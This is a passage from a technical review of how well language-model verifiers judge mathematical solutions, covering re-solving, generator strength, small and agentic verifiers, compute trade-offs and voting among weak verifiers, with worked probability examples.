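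The argument holds in mathematics only if judging a written solution takes less ability than producing one. The verifier must also judge the solution as written rather than solve the problem itself, and a strong generator's mistakes must be about as easy to find as a weak generator's.

### When checking is provably easier

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem where checking a solution is provably easier than finding one, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. In this problem, Unique-SAT, the solver gets a logical formula and must find the only combination of true and false values that satisfies it. A verifier can quickly check that a proposed solution gives every variable one value and satisfies each clause. But under the assumption that the problem classes RP and NP differ, no efficient algorithm,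 even a randomised one, can find the solution for every such formula.

They also describe a case where checking is as hard as solving. Suppose a problem has only one acceptable solution, each step comes from a short list of options, and the verifier can check after every step whether the steps so far are correct. A generator can then find the solution by trying options until the verifier accepts one, and repeating this for each step. A solution of 20 steps with 50 options each takes at most 1,000 checks, although there are 50^20 possible sequences. An efficient verifier of this kind can therefore be used to generate solutions efficiently.

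The verifier in the 20-step example has to know the way to the solution, because it rejects even valid steps that lead nowhere, while a verifier that judges only the finished solution doesn't need to know this. Some process verifiers are closer to the 20-step example. Math-Shepherd's training labels, for instance, mark a step as good if the model can reach the correct answer from it, so judging a step depends partly on knowing how to solve the problem.

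Most mathematical solutions in ordinary language fit neither case neatly. A final answer such as 13/18 cannot easily be checked on its own, so the verifier has to follow the reasoning or solve the problem again. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared checking with solving across 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks. Verifiers did best relative to solvers, and verification improved results most, on Sudoku, logic puzzles similar to Unique-SAT, and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the AIME school competition). Verification helped less on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

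Checking therefore seems comparatively easy in mathematics. But Lu and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy as a verifier closely followed its accuracy as a solver across tasks. The AIME result may also be too favourable, because some models could have seen similar problems in training.

### Verifiers often solve the problem again

A language model may not use an easier way to check an answer even when one exists. Zhou and colleagues read verifiers' written reasoning and found that the verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the generator's.

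In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which are the same colour, and the bags end up with the same contents if he returns either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. A 3-billion-parameter generator solved this correctly. GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, treated only the exact ball Alice had moved as a valid return, calculated 1/5, and rejected the correct solution.

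GPT-4.1-mini examined GPT-4o's verdicts on up to 5,000 correct solutions at each difficulty level to measure how often a wrongful rejection contained a mistake in the verifier's own attempt at an answer. The share rose with difficulty, reaching 39.1% on hard problems. Re-solving is a major cause of wrongful rejections, but about 60% of those on hard problems need a different explanation, even though the criteria counted a partial or implied answer as an attempt.

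Multiple-choice questions also provide indirect evidence that verifiers re-solve the problem and compare answers. On hard logical reasoning questions, some verifiers did worse than a coin toss in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Re-solving can explain this. If a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one, it rejects every correct solution. It accepts a wrong solution whenever the generator chose the same option, which happens half the time if the choices are random. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%. Mathematics problems rarely show this effect, because two models are less likely to reach the same wrong number by chance.

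A verifier that only re-solved problems could still be useful, even though it wouldn't benefit from checking being easier than solving. Its true positive rate would be its own solve rate, and its false positive rate would be the chance that it reached the same wrong answer as the generator. If it solved a problem 40% of the time and repeated the generator's wrong answer 10% of the time, the odds that a solution was correct would be 4 times higher once the verifier accepted it, although the verifier would reject 60% of correct solutions. A greater danger than these rejections is that the two models make the same mistakes, which would raise the false positive rate.

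### Harder problems lead to more wrongful rejections

The main experiment in *Variation in Verification* measured how verifiers' error rates change with the problem and the generator. It used GPT-4o and 14 open models as both generators and verifiers. The open models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 2,347 mathematics problems came from eight benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to olympiad questions. Zhou and colleagues also tested 1,196 general knowledge questions and 901 language reasoning questions, with broadly similar results.

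Each of the 15 models wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the models' average solve rate. For each problem, they chose eight solutions per generator, four correct and four wrong where possible, and every verifier judged them. The verifiers were generative, and their responses ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

Across model families and sizes, verifiers accepted a larger share of correct solutions (the true positive rate) on easier problems. The share of wrong solutions they rejected (the true negative rate, 1 − f) showed no consistent relationship with difficulty. If verifiers often re-solve problems, that could explain the higher true positive rate on easier ones, since a verifier that can't solve a problem will often reject a correct solution to it.

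These extra rejections lower the precision ceiling less than one might expect under the odds formula. If f is 0.3 and the generator solves a hard problem 10% of the time, reducing the verifier's true positive rate from 0.95 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 26% to 21%. The ceiling was already low because 90% of the solutions were wrong.

Measuring difficulty this way requires reference answers, which a working system lacks. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers estimated difficulty from the disagreement among eight answers by a 3-billion-parameter model. A system could therefore roughly predict on which problems its verifier will reject correct solutions.

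### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Learning theory gives one reason to expect trouble when the generator changes. Balcan and colleagues consider a learner that chooses a verifier from a finite set H, using labelled solutions, where at least one member of H makes no mistakes. To have an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs no more than

(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

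labelled solutions. With a million candidate verifiers, a 5% error rate and 99% confidence, that is about 370. But the guarantee covers only new solutions from the same source as the training examples, and a stronger generator is a different source.

Balcan and colleagues show that a learner can also find a verifier that never accepts a faulty solution, whatever its source. But if problems have many correct solutions and the learner sees only one for each, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, |H|, rather than to the logarithm of |H|.

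The verifiers in *Variation in Verification* were general-purpose models, not specially trained on any generator's solutions, but they too rejected fewer of the wrong solutions by stronger generators. To compare generators on the same problems, Zhou and colleagues measured true negative rates only on problems where every generator had written at least one wrong solution. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The true negative rate fell similarly for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subjects. True positive rates were already high and rose slightly with stronger generators.

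As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of the wrong solutions from Qwen3-32B, even though it has more than twice as many parameters. A verifier that is much larger than the generator won't necessarily catch its errors.

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and the generator solves a problem half the time. With Llama-3.1-8B's errors, f is 0.32, so by the odds formula, acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 2.8, and the precision ceiling is about 74%. With Qwen3-32B's errors, f is 0.83, so the multiplier is 1.08 and the ceiling is about 52%. Even if the verifier accepted every correct solution, that ceiling would rise to only 55%.

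A stronger generator usually solves the problem more often, which offsets some of the loss. But with f at 0.83, the ceiling would reach 74% only if the generator solved the problem 72% of the time on its own, and the verifier would then add less than two points.

A verifier can miss an error in a solution even when it can solve the problem itself, as one pair of solutions shows. Paul and Jesse each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both numbers are odd or both are 2, so the answer is 25/36 + 1/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added all of them, including the one with an odd sum, and answered 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, spotted the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o's only mistake was to forget that both could choose 2, which led it to answer 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B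 repeated GPT-4o's claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted the solution.

The verifier could solve this problem, but it seems to have worked out its own answer only when the solution looked wrong, and to have followed the solution's reasoning when the solution looked right. When Zhou and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B to solve every problem before verifying the solution, its true negative rate still fell as generators became stronger.

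They also used GPT-4.1-mini to check nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these errors. This fits the suspicion of Cobbe and colleagues that verifiers rely on coarse heuristics, since a verifier that mainly detects surface errors will find fewer of them in a strong generator's solutions.

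Wrong reference answers could explain part of the fall. The marking program would label correct solutions to those problems as errors, and a verifier that accepted them would appear to have missed an error. Strong generators would produce more of these mislabelled solutions. Such problems would also tend to pass the researchers' filter, since every generator would appear to have got them wrong. The researchers used several checking programs and two language models to recognise correct answers in unusual formats, but that would not correct a wrong reference answer.

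The pattern held in follow-up tests with Qwen3-235B as the verifier and with two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before judging, although the true negative rates of those two for strong generators appear to have fallen only to the middle of the range. All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Current generators are much stronger, which should make their errors harder to catch, but current verifiers are stronger too, and the experiment cannot show which change has had more effect.

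### A verifier can reduce the advantage of a larger generator

A verifier catches more of a weak generator's errors than a strong one's, so it can narrow the difference between their results. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the verifier on 181 fairly easy problems, which the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. Without verification, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered the solutions, the difference was 2.5 points. This example is more favourable than most. Over whole subjects, verification mostly closed 30% to 50% of the difference between a weaker and a stronger generator.

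The improvement was largest for weak to medium-strength generators. The very weakest produced too few correct solutions, while the strongest made errors that GPT-4o rarely rejected. This may help explain why Yue and Qu gained so little from a larger generator in their geometry experiment, since the larger generator's wrong solutions may also have been harder to reject.

### What a more able verifier adds

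If strong generators make subtler errors, the natural response is to use a more able verifier. Averaged over all problems, verifiers that solved more problems were also better judges, and the relationship was nearly linear. But Zhou and colleagues found large differences between easy, medium and hard problems.

A verifier's solve rate and its balanced accuracy were most clearly related on problems that the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time, where the correlation was above 0.9. But balanced accuracy rose only modestly with solve rate. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 70% for a model that solved about 50%.

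On hard mathematics problems, with average solve rates of 10% to 30%, verification accuracy levelled off at around 65% after some initial gains. On those with rates of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and the larger Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged solutions with about 70% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier must solve a problem fairly reliably before its judgement improves much, and that none of their models did so on the hardest problems.

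Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, so solving ability no longer distinguished them as verifiers, but their balanced accuracy still differed by about ten points. A model can know how to solve a problem and still accept a wrong solution to it, as the example with the primes showed. A developer choosing a verifier for easy problems therefore has to directly test how well it judges solutions.

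These results suggest that a verifier that is weak at solving problems is at the greatest disadvantage on problems of medium difficulty. Verification can also make a large difference on these problems, because the generator produces many correct and many wrong solutions.

### Why a small verifier can appear to match GPT-4o

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers for weak, medium and strong generators. The stronger the generator, the smaller GPT-4o's advantage, because neither verifier helped strong generators much. Each improved their share of correct solutions by at most about ten points. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that a 7-billion-parameter verifier is enough for a strong generator.

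The formula shows why the difference between verifiers shrinks. Suppose the generator solves a problem half the time and two verifiers both accept 95% of correct solutions. If they accept 20% and 30% of wrong ones, their ceilings are 83% and 76%. If they accept 70% and 80%, their ceilings are 58% and 54%. The same ten-point difference in false positive rates changes the ceiling about half as much when both rates are high. In the experiment, the verifiers' false positive rates also moved closer together as the generator became stronger.

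GPT-4o's advantage was also small on very easy problems, since nearly all the solutions were already correct. On the hardest problems, greater ability did not make verifiers much more accurate. The choice of verifier mattered for problems of intermediate difficulty. In a further test of how to choose between the two verifiers, GPT-4o was only slightly better on the hardest group of problems but led to substantially higher accuracy on a somewhat easier group labeled "hard."

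A small verifier is a sensible choice when a larger one would add almost nothing, because it uses less compute. But in some of those cases it may be better to use no verifier at all. An experiment would show that a small verifier is enough for a strong generator only if the larger verifier improved results substantially and the small one achieved the same improvement.

### Missed errors, or a threshold that is too lenient?

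Zhou and colleagues measured verification by the share of correct solutions among all those a verifier accepted. This measure corresponds to the precision ceiling, not to best-of-n selection by top score. A verifier that accepts too many wrong solutions could still rank correct ones above them.

Iyengar found evidence of this in verifiers that give numerical scores. He compared how 19 reward models scored MATH-500 solutions by the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With the same acceptance threshold for both generators, the larger generator's wrong solutions passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models. He then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct solutions passed. The larger generator's wrong solutions then passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given the larger generator's solutions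 higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

A shift of this kind does no harm in best-of-n selection, because raising the scores of all of one generator's candidates by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. This does not help with pass-or-fail checks, which give no finer score to rank by and have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar also looked at programming problems, using a fixed set of tests as the verifier and a more extensive set as the reference. The share of wrong programs that passed the fixed tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

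The generative verifiers in *Variation in Verification* gave verdicts, not scores, so it is unclear which explanation applies to them. Suppose each verdict comes from comparing an underlying score with a threshold, and the scores of correct and wrong solutions are normally distributed with equal spread. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.32 would then rank a random correct solution above a random wrong one 89% of the time. If it became more lenient until f reached 0.83, t would rise to 0.997 and the ranking would be just as good. If t rose only to 0.97, that figure would fall to 74%. Zhou and colleagues report that true positive rates approached 1 for strong generators, which is consistent with both values of t.

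Other evidence suggests that leniency is not the whole explanation. The Math-Shepherd verifier ranked solutions by score, without a threshold, but still fell behind majority voting when the generator improved. The example with the primes also looks like a missed error, since the verifier repeated the false claim in its own words. Iyengar's test covers only two generators from one series, and it measures how many reward models favoured the larger generator's errors, not how well any of them ranked solutions to the same problem. His result is a good reason not to treat a rising false positive rate as proof of worse ranking, but it does not show that ranking is unaffected.

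### Verifiers that resemble the generator

Around the same time as *Variation in Verification*, Lu and colleagues examined whether a verifier is more likely to miss errors by models like itself. They measured verifier gain, the precision ceiling minus the generator's unaided accuracy. Across 144 pairings, verifier gain predicted how much accuracy improved when the generator kept trying, up to ten times, until the verifier accepted a solution.

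Gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions, larger when it judged other models in its family, and generally largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more similar in content, even if the models came from different families. This is a danger for verifiers that re-solve problems, because similar models are more likely to make the same mistakes.

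Generator strength could explain part of the difference between families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were the best problem-solvers in the study, so when they judged other families, they were mostly judging weaker generators, whose errors are easier to catch. Weaker generators also have more room for improvement. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from judging themselves partly because they already check their work while solving. Any errors left after that check are ones the same model has already missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

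Similarity between verifier and generator may also have exaggerated the fall in Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate from 68% to 17%. The first figure is for answers from a Llama model and the second for answers from a newer Qwen model, so the generators differ in family as well as strength. Similarity is unlikely to be the main cause, since nearly all verifiers caught fewer errors by stronger generators, but the fall might have been smaller with an equally strong generator from another developer.

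Lu and colleagues found that larger verifiers consistently rejected fewer correct solutions, but their false positive rates did not change steadily with size and often rose. These results are averages over nine tasks, only some of them mathematical. If the same pattern holds for mathematics alone, a larger verifier could be more accurate overall and still barely improve selection, because accepting a few more correct solutions hardly raises the precision ceiling.

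## Small verifiers that reason before judging

A developer can try to improve a small verifier without adding parameters by training it specifically to check answers or by letting it do more checking before each verdict. A generative verifier allows both, but a scalar verifier allows only the training, because it does no more work on a subtle error than on an obvious one.

### How a written check becomes a score

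Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, describe a procedure that later studies have largely kept:

1. The verifier receives the problem, one candidate solution and the instruction "Let's verify step by step."
2. It writes out a check of the solution, usually line by line.
3. A fixed question follows the check: "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?"
4. The score is the probability that the verifier gives to "Yes" as the next word.
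5. The verifier repeats steps 2 to 4 with a freshly sampled check each time, and the system averages the scores.

For a problem x, a solution y and K written checks v_1 to v_K, the score is:

score(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ P(Yes | x, y, v_i)

Best-of-n submits the solution with the highest average probability of "Yes" across the verifier's checks. Zhang and colleagues used 32 checks per solution. This probability is more useful than the word itself because it also ranks the solutions that the verifier accepts.

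The same method works for process verifiers. The verifier in *GenPRM* (2025) assigns each step a probability of "Yes", and it can first write and run a short program to test the step.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how a written check can help. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays for Netflix at $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. He saves $34. The candidate solution treated $10 as the price of Hulu and Disney Plus together, so it priced the bundle at $8 and answered $42. A scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the bundle's price as $16, and its average score for the solution was 0.0015. It had re-solved only that step, which is easier than re-solving the whole problem.

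Written checks can also contain mistakes. In another example, a solution correctly converted 90 minutes to 1.5 hours in one line but failed to do so in the next. The check flagged both lines as errors. Its final verdict was right, but an unfounded objection like this could easily lead the verifier to reject a correct solution.

Averaging several checks reduces the effect of such slips. Suppose a single check accepts a correct solution 70% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. With one check each, the correct solution outscores the wrong one about 65% of the time, counting ties as half a win. With 32 independent checks each, this rises to about 99%. Averaging cannot correct a mistake that the verifier makes every time.

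### Gemma verifiers against a prompted Gemini

The main experiment in *Generative Verifiers* used models that are now old. The generator was Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, released in 2023. For the verifiers, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three of Google's smaller open models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on GSM8K problems.

Gemini 1.0 Pro also wrote the checks that the verifiers learned from. To make these checks more reliable, the researchers gave it a second solution that had reached the correct answer, and discarded any check whose verdict disagreed with the answer key. The Gemma verifiers did not receive a second solution in training or at test time. Training them to write correct solutions as well made them better at verification.

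When the 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among 16 solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% for a single solution to 93.4%. On MATH-500, which is much harder than anything in the verifier's fine-tuning data, accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6% with 32 solutions. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without first writing out its reasoning did about as well as a scalar verifier or slightly better, so most of the improvement over scalar verifiers came from the written reasoning.

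Zhang and colleagues also prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to judge the solutions, without fine-tuning it. On GSM8K, fine-tuning more than made up for the Gemma verifiers' weaker general ability. All three sizes picked correct solutions more often than Gemini did, even though Gemini also wrote 32 checks per solution.

However, Gemini was judging solutions it had written, and Lu and colleagues later found that models gain least from verification when they judge their own solutions. A different model of similar ability might have been harder to beat. The paper also doesn't give a parameter count for Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the result shows that a verifier can be less capable than its generator, but not how much smaller it can be.

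Size still mattered among the Gemma verifiers. On MATH, the larger ones classified solutions more accurately and selected better, whether they were scalar or generative. The generative verifier was better than the scalar one at every size. Written checking therefore improved a verifier of a given size, but it did not remove the advantage of a larger one. (The 9-billion-parameter model also belongs to a newer generation than the other two, so part of its lead may come from that.)

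On MATH, the generative verifier needed only five solutions, 6.4 times fewer, to match the accuracy the scalar verifier reached with 32. But it checked each solution 32 times, so it had to write 160 checks, while the scalar verifier only had to read 32 solutions.

### How many checks a solution needs

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) included the compute used for verification in their comparisons. Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both generator and verifier on 128 MATH problems. They fine-tuned one copy as a verifier on checks written by GPT-4o, which had seen the reference solutions, and compared it with the original model prompted to verify.

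The fine-tuned verifier matched the prompted one with up to 16 times less compute, because its checks were better and the system needed fewer of them. It also reached higher accuracy overall. Both verifiers had 8 billion parameters, so the difference came from training.

Singhi and colleagues still found that a small number of checks was not competitive and that at least 32 per solution were usually needed. They suggest that individual checks are noisy, which fits the averaging example above. A check could also be up to twice as long as a solution, so most of the compute went into verification.

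Majority voting was therefore more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier at equal compute, until the compute budget was large. The verifier with 32 checks was more accurate when both methods used the same number of solutions. The verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%.

The benefit was greater on harder problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the verifier improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems harder than those in its training data, it nearly doubled voting's accuracy, though it used 256 times as much compute.

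Singhi and colleagues then asked how a growing budget should be divided. They tried up to 128 solutions with up to 128 checks each and found the best combination for each level of compute, C. The best number of solutions, S, and of checks per solution, V, followed these trends:

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the compute, a system should draw about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also fine-tuned as a verifier, the scaling exponents were 0.75 for solutions and 0.32 for checks per solution. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which verified without fine-tuning, they were 0.69 and 0.43. The exponents differ considerably, but in each case the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution.

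These experiments always used the same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, as generator and verifier. They measure how much training and repeated checking can improve a verifier, but not whether either can make up for having fewer parameters. Testing that requires a verifier smaller than its generator or a comparison between verifiers of different sizes.

### Why small reasoning models fail as judges without training

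The verifiers in Singhi and colleagues' main experiment wrote fairly short checks. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *Process Reward Models That Think* that small reasoning models often fail to give a usable verdict, although their training might be expected to make them better judges.

They tested four open reasoning models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on two difficult parts of ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution. Some of the models' checks repeated themselves or reached the length limit. Others tried to solve the problem from scratch and never gave a verdict in the required form. For the 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks were usually under 3,000 tokens long, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. Longer checks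 were therefore not reliably better, though difficult problems may have caused both the length and the wrong verdicts.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on just 1,000 checks written by the 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They used only checks whose verdict on every step matched human labels. Fine-tuning even the largest model took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

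All four models improved after fine-tuning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained the most, more than 70 points on a 100-point scale that rewards both finding errors and passing correct solutions. It must have started below 30, and it gave far fewer unusable verdicts after fine-tuning, so some of the gain came from learning to complete the task rather than from better mathematical judgement. The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model scored highest, ahead of the model with more than twice as many parameters.

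The fine-tuned verifiers also selected answers better than scalar process verifiers that Khalifa and colleagues had trained from the same base models on about 700,000 step labels. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter version outperformed its scalar counterpart at guiding the solution search of a generator with twice as many parameters.

Training also affected whether longer checking helped. Given the same larger number of tokens to think with, a fine-tuned verifier outperformed a prompted judge by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench. Extra tokens therefore seem to be a better substitute for parameters once a model has learned to use them.

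### An 8-billion-parameter verifier for a 32-billion-parameter generator

In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) tested a verifier with a quarter of its generator's parameters. Their "explanatory verifier" is Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning to read two solutions together, explain its reasoning, and rate each solution from 0 to 10.

The reward encouraged ratings that reflected the verifier's uncertainty. It converted a rating v to a probability, q = 0.1 + 0.08v, and gave the verifier ln q if the solution was correct and ln(1 − q) if it was wrong. Rating a correct solution 10 gave a reward of about −0.1, while rating it 0 gave −2.3. If a solution has a 60% chance of being correct, the expected reward is highest at a rating of 6.25, where q = 0.6.

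Before training, the model gave high ratings to almost everything. Afterwards, it was much better at recognising when both solutions were wrong, a case in which majority voting can only pick a wrong answer. But it hardly improved at solving problems itself. On AIME 2025, it solved 68% of problems on a single attempt, up from 66%. A model's judgement can therefore improve substantially without more parameters or much more solving ability.

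Garg and colleagues used the verifier to decide when to stop sampling. The generator wrote two solutions, and it wrote more only if the verifier judged both wrong, up to a fixed limit. With solutions from Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, the system reached an accuracy of 0.77 and used 75% as many tokens as majority voting. The verifier remained useful even though it had trained only on solutions from Qwen3-8B, a weaker model in the same series.

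Unlike plain best-of-n, this retry system can save tokens on easy problems by accepting an early solution. Its results depend more on whether the verifier accepts the right solutions than on how well it ranks a large pool. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small verifier can reduce sampling, but weaker evidence that it could find the best of 32 or 128 candidates. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 0.77 means about 23 correct answers.

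### Agentic verifiers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters

*AgentV-RL* (Jiazheng Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested small verifiers on larger pools of candidates. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and every verifier chose from the same 128.

The agentic verifier checks each solution twice. The first check works forwards from the problem to see whether each step follows. The second works backwards from the conclusion to see whether the solution meets all the conditions in the problem. Each time, the verifier plans what to check, checks each item, running Python where a calculation would help, and then gives a verdict. The solution's score is the average probability of "True" over the two verdicts.

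They applied this procedure to Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter version, first on 15,000 examples of successful checks and then with reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with 128 candidates.

| Verifier | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Agentic, untrained | 62.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Agentic, untrained | 68.0% |
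| Qwen3, 4B | Agentic, reported both as untrained and as trained | 79.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | One prompted check | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | One prompted check | 45.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B | Agentic, trained | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Scalar process verifier | 70.2% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar outcome verifier | 55.4% |

The 79.0% is probably the trained verifier's result, although the paper presents the first three rows as a comparison of untrained verifiers. The figures for the supposedly untrained 4-billion-parameter verifier are identical to those for the trained one on two benchmarks, with 32, 64 and 128 candidates. On one of these benchmarks, Gaokao2023, they are up to 5.5 points higher than those for a single prompted check, but according to the paper's text, the untrained procedure adds at most 2.6 points.

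The increase from 68.0% to 79.0% therefore probably combines the effects of size and training. Training does not confound the comparison between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, where the larger verifier was 5.8 points more accurate, so size mattered even with the more elaborate checking procedure.

The smallest verifier, with less than a tenth of the generator's parameters, nevertheless selected answers better than a scalar verifier with 70 billion parameters. It also did slightly better than the trained agentic verifier built on Llama 3, which has 13 times as many parameters. The choice of base model can outweigh a large difference in size.

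These comparisons favour the small verifiers in some respects. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained to score the general quality of responses, not specifically to check mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter process verifier, which did specialise in mathematics, beat both smaller agentic verifiers. It also scored 95.4% on GSM8K, compared with 93.3% for the trained agentic verifier. The main results leave out majority voting, so we can't tell from them whether the 0.6-billion-parameter verifier was worth using.

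The agentic verifier also uses Python for part of the arithmetic, so some of its ability comes from outside its parameters. Python's contribution was fairly small, since the 4-billion-parameter verifier still reached 77.4% without it. Most of the verifier's advantage over a single prompted check therefore came from the checking procedure and training.

With the additional checking, the agentic verifier wrote an average of 8,349 tokens per verdict, compared with 2,560 for a single prompted check. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so this 4-billion-parameter model used about as much compute per verdict as a 70-billion-parameter scalar verifier uses to read a 480-token solution. The agentic verifier was far more accurate than the 70-billion-parameter one, with about a seventeenth of the parameters.

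### Is there a minimum useful size?

A verifier is useful only if it beats majority voting. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a 1.7-billion-parameter model can do so. The model reads all the candidate answers together and picks the best one, instead of scoring each separately.

They trained the selector by reinforcement learning on sets of 2 to 16 solutions, rewarding it for choosing a correct one. All the mathematics solutions in training came from Qwen3-1.7B, and at most half of each set were correct. They then tested the selector on eight solutions per problem from generators with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The following results are for the largest generator, Qwen3-8B, on three competitions, including the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

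| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 76.3% | 69.2% | 40.4% |
| Majority voting | 83.8% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| 1.7B selector, prompted | 78.8% | 72.9% | 46.3% |
| 1.7B selector, trained | 85.8% | 78.3% | 56.3% |
| 8B selector, prompted | 86.3% | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| Coverage | 90.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Without training, the small selector did better than a single solution but worse than voting in eight of the nine combinations of generator and competition. With training, it beat voting in all nine and roughly matched a prompted model that had 6 billion more parameters and was almost five times its size.

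The trained selector's lead over voting was about two points or less for every generator on both years of AIME. Each competition has only 30 problems, so two points is less than one problem. On HMMT, the lead was 5 to 11 points. A selector that takes all the candidates together has information about which answer is most common, so some of its accuracy may come from favoring that answer. A verifier that scores each solution separately does not have this information.

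Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the untrained model did poorly because small models are so used to writing solutions that they struggle to follow other instructions. Khalifa and colleagues saw similar behaviour when their reasoning models solved the problem instead of judging the solution. Testing a prompted model can therefore overestimate the minimum useful size, because the results partly depend on how well the model follows an unfamiliar instruction.

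Any minimum must also depend on the difficulty of the problems. In the TinyGSM experiment, a scalar verifier with 125 million parameters improved accuracy on grade-school mathematics compared with a single solution. On competition problems, the smallest models that Khalifa, Toshniwal and their colleagues trained as verifiers or selectors had 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. Both became useful with training, so the minimum for trained models on such problems is probably below 1.5 billion parameters, at least for generators of up to about 8 billion parameters.

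## Combining several weak verifiers

A developer with several weak verifiers can combine their verdicts instead of training or enlarging any one of them. Researchers call a verifier weak if it makes many errors, but it can still be as large as the generator or larger. Evidence that weak verifiers can together match an accurate one therefore doesn't show that several small verifiers can do the work of a large one.

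### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose that three verifiers each accept 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and that the system accepts a solution when at least two of them do. If the verifiers make their errors independently, the majority accepts a correct solution with probability

T = 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

and a wrong one with probability

F = 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216

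Both rates are better than a single verifier's. By the odds formula, the odds that a solution is correct rise by a factor of 2.7 when one verifier accepts it and by a factor of 4.1 when the majority does. For a problem that the generator solves 30% of the time, majority voting raises the precision ceiling from 53% to 64%.

If all three verifiers make the same errors on the same solutions, their verdicts always agree, so a majority vote accepts exactly the solutions that any one of them would accept. The ceiling stays at 53%, although the system does three times as much checking.

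The table extends the example to other voting rules, again for a solve rate of 30%.

| Rule | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Odds multiplied by | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 53% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 89.6% | 21.6% | 4.1 | 64% |
| Majority of nine, independent errors | 98.0% | 9.9% | 9.9 | 81% |
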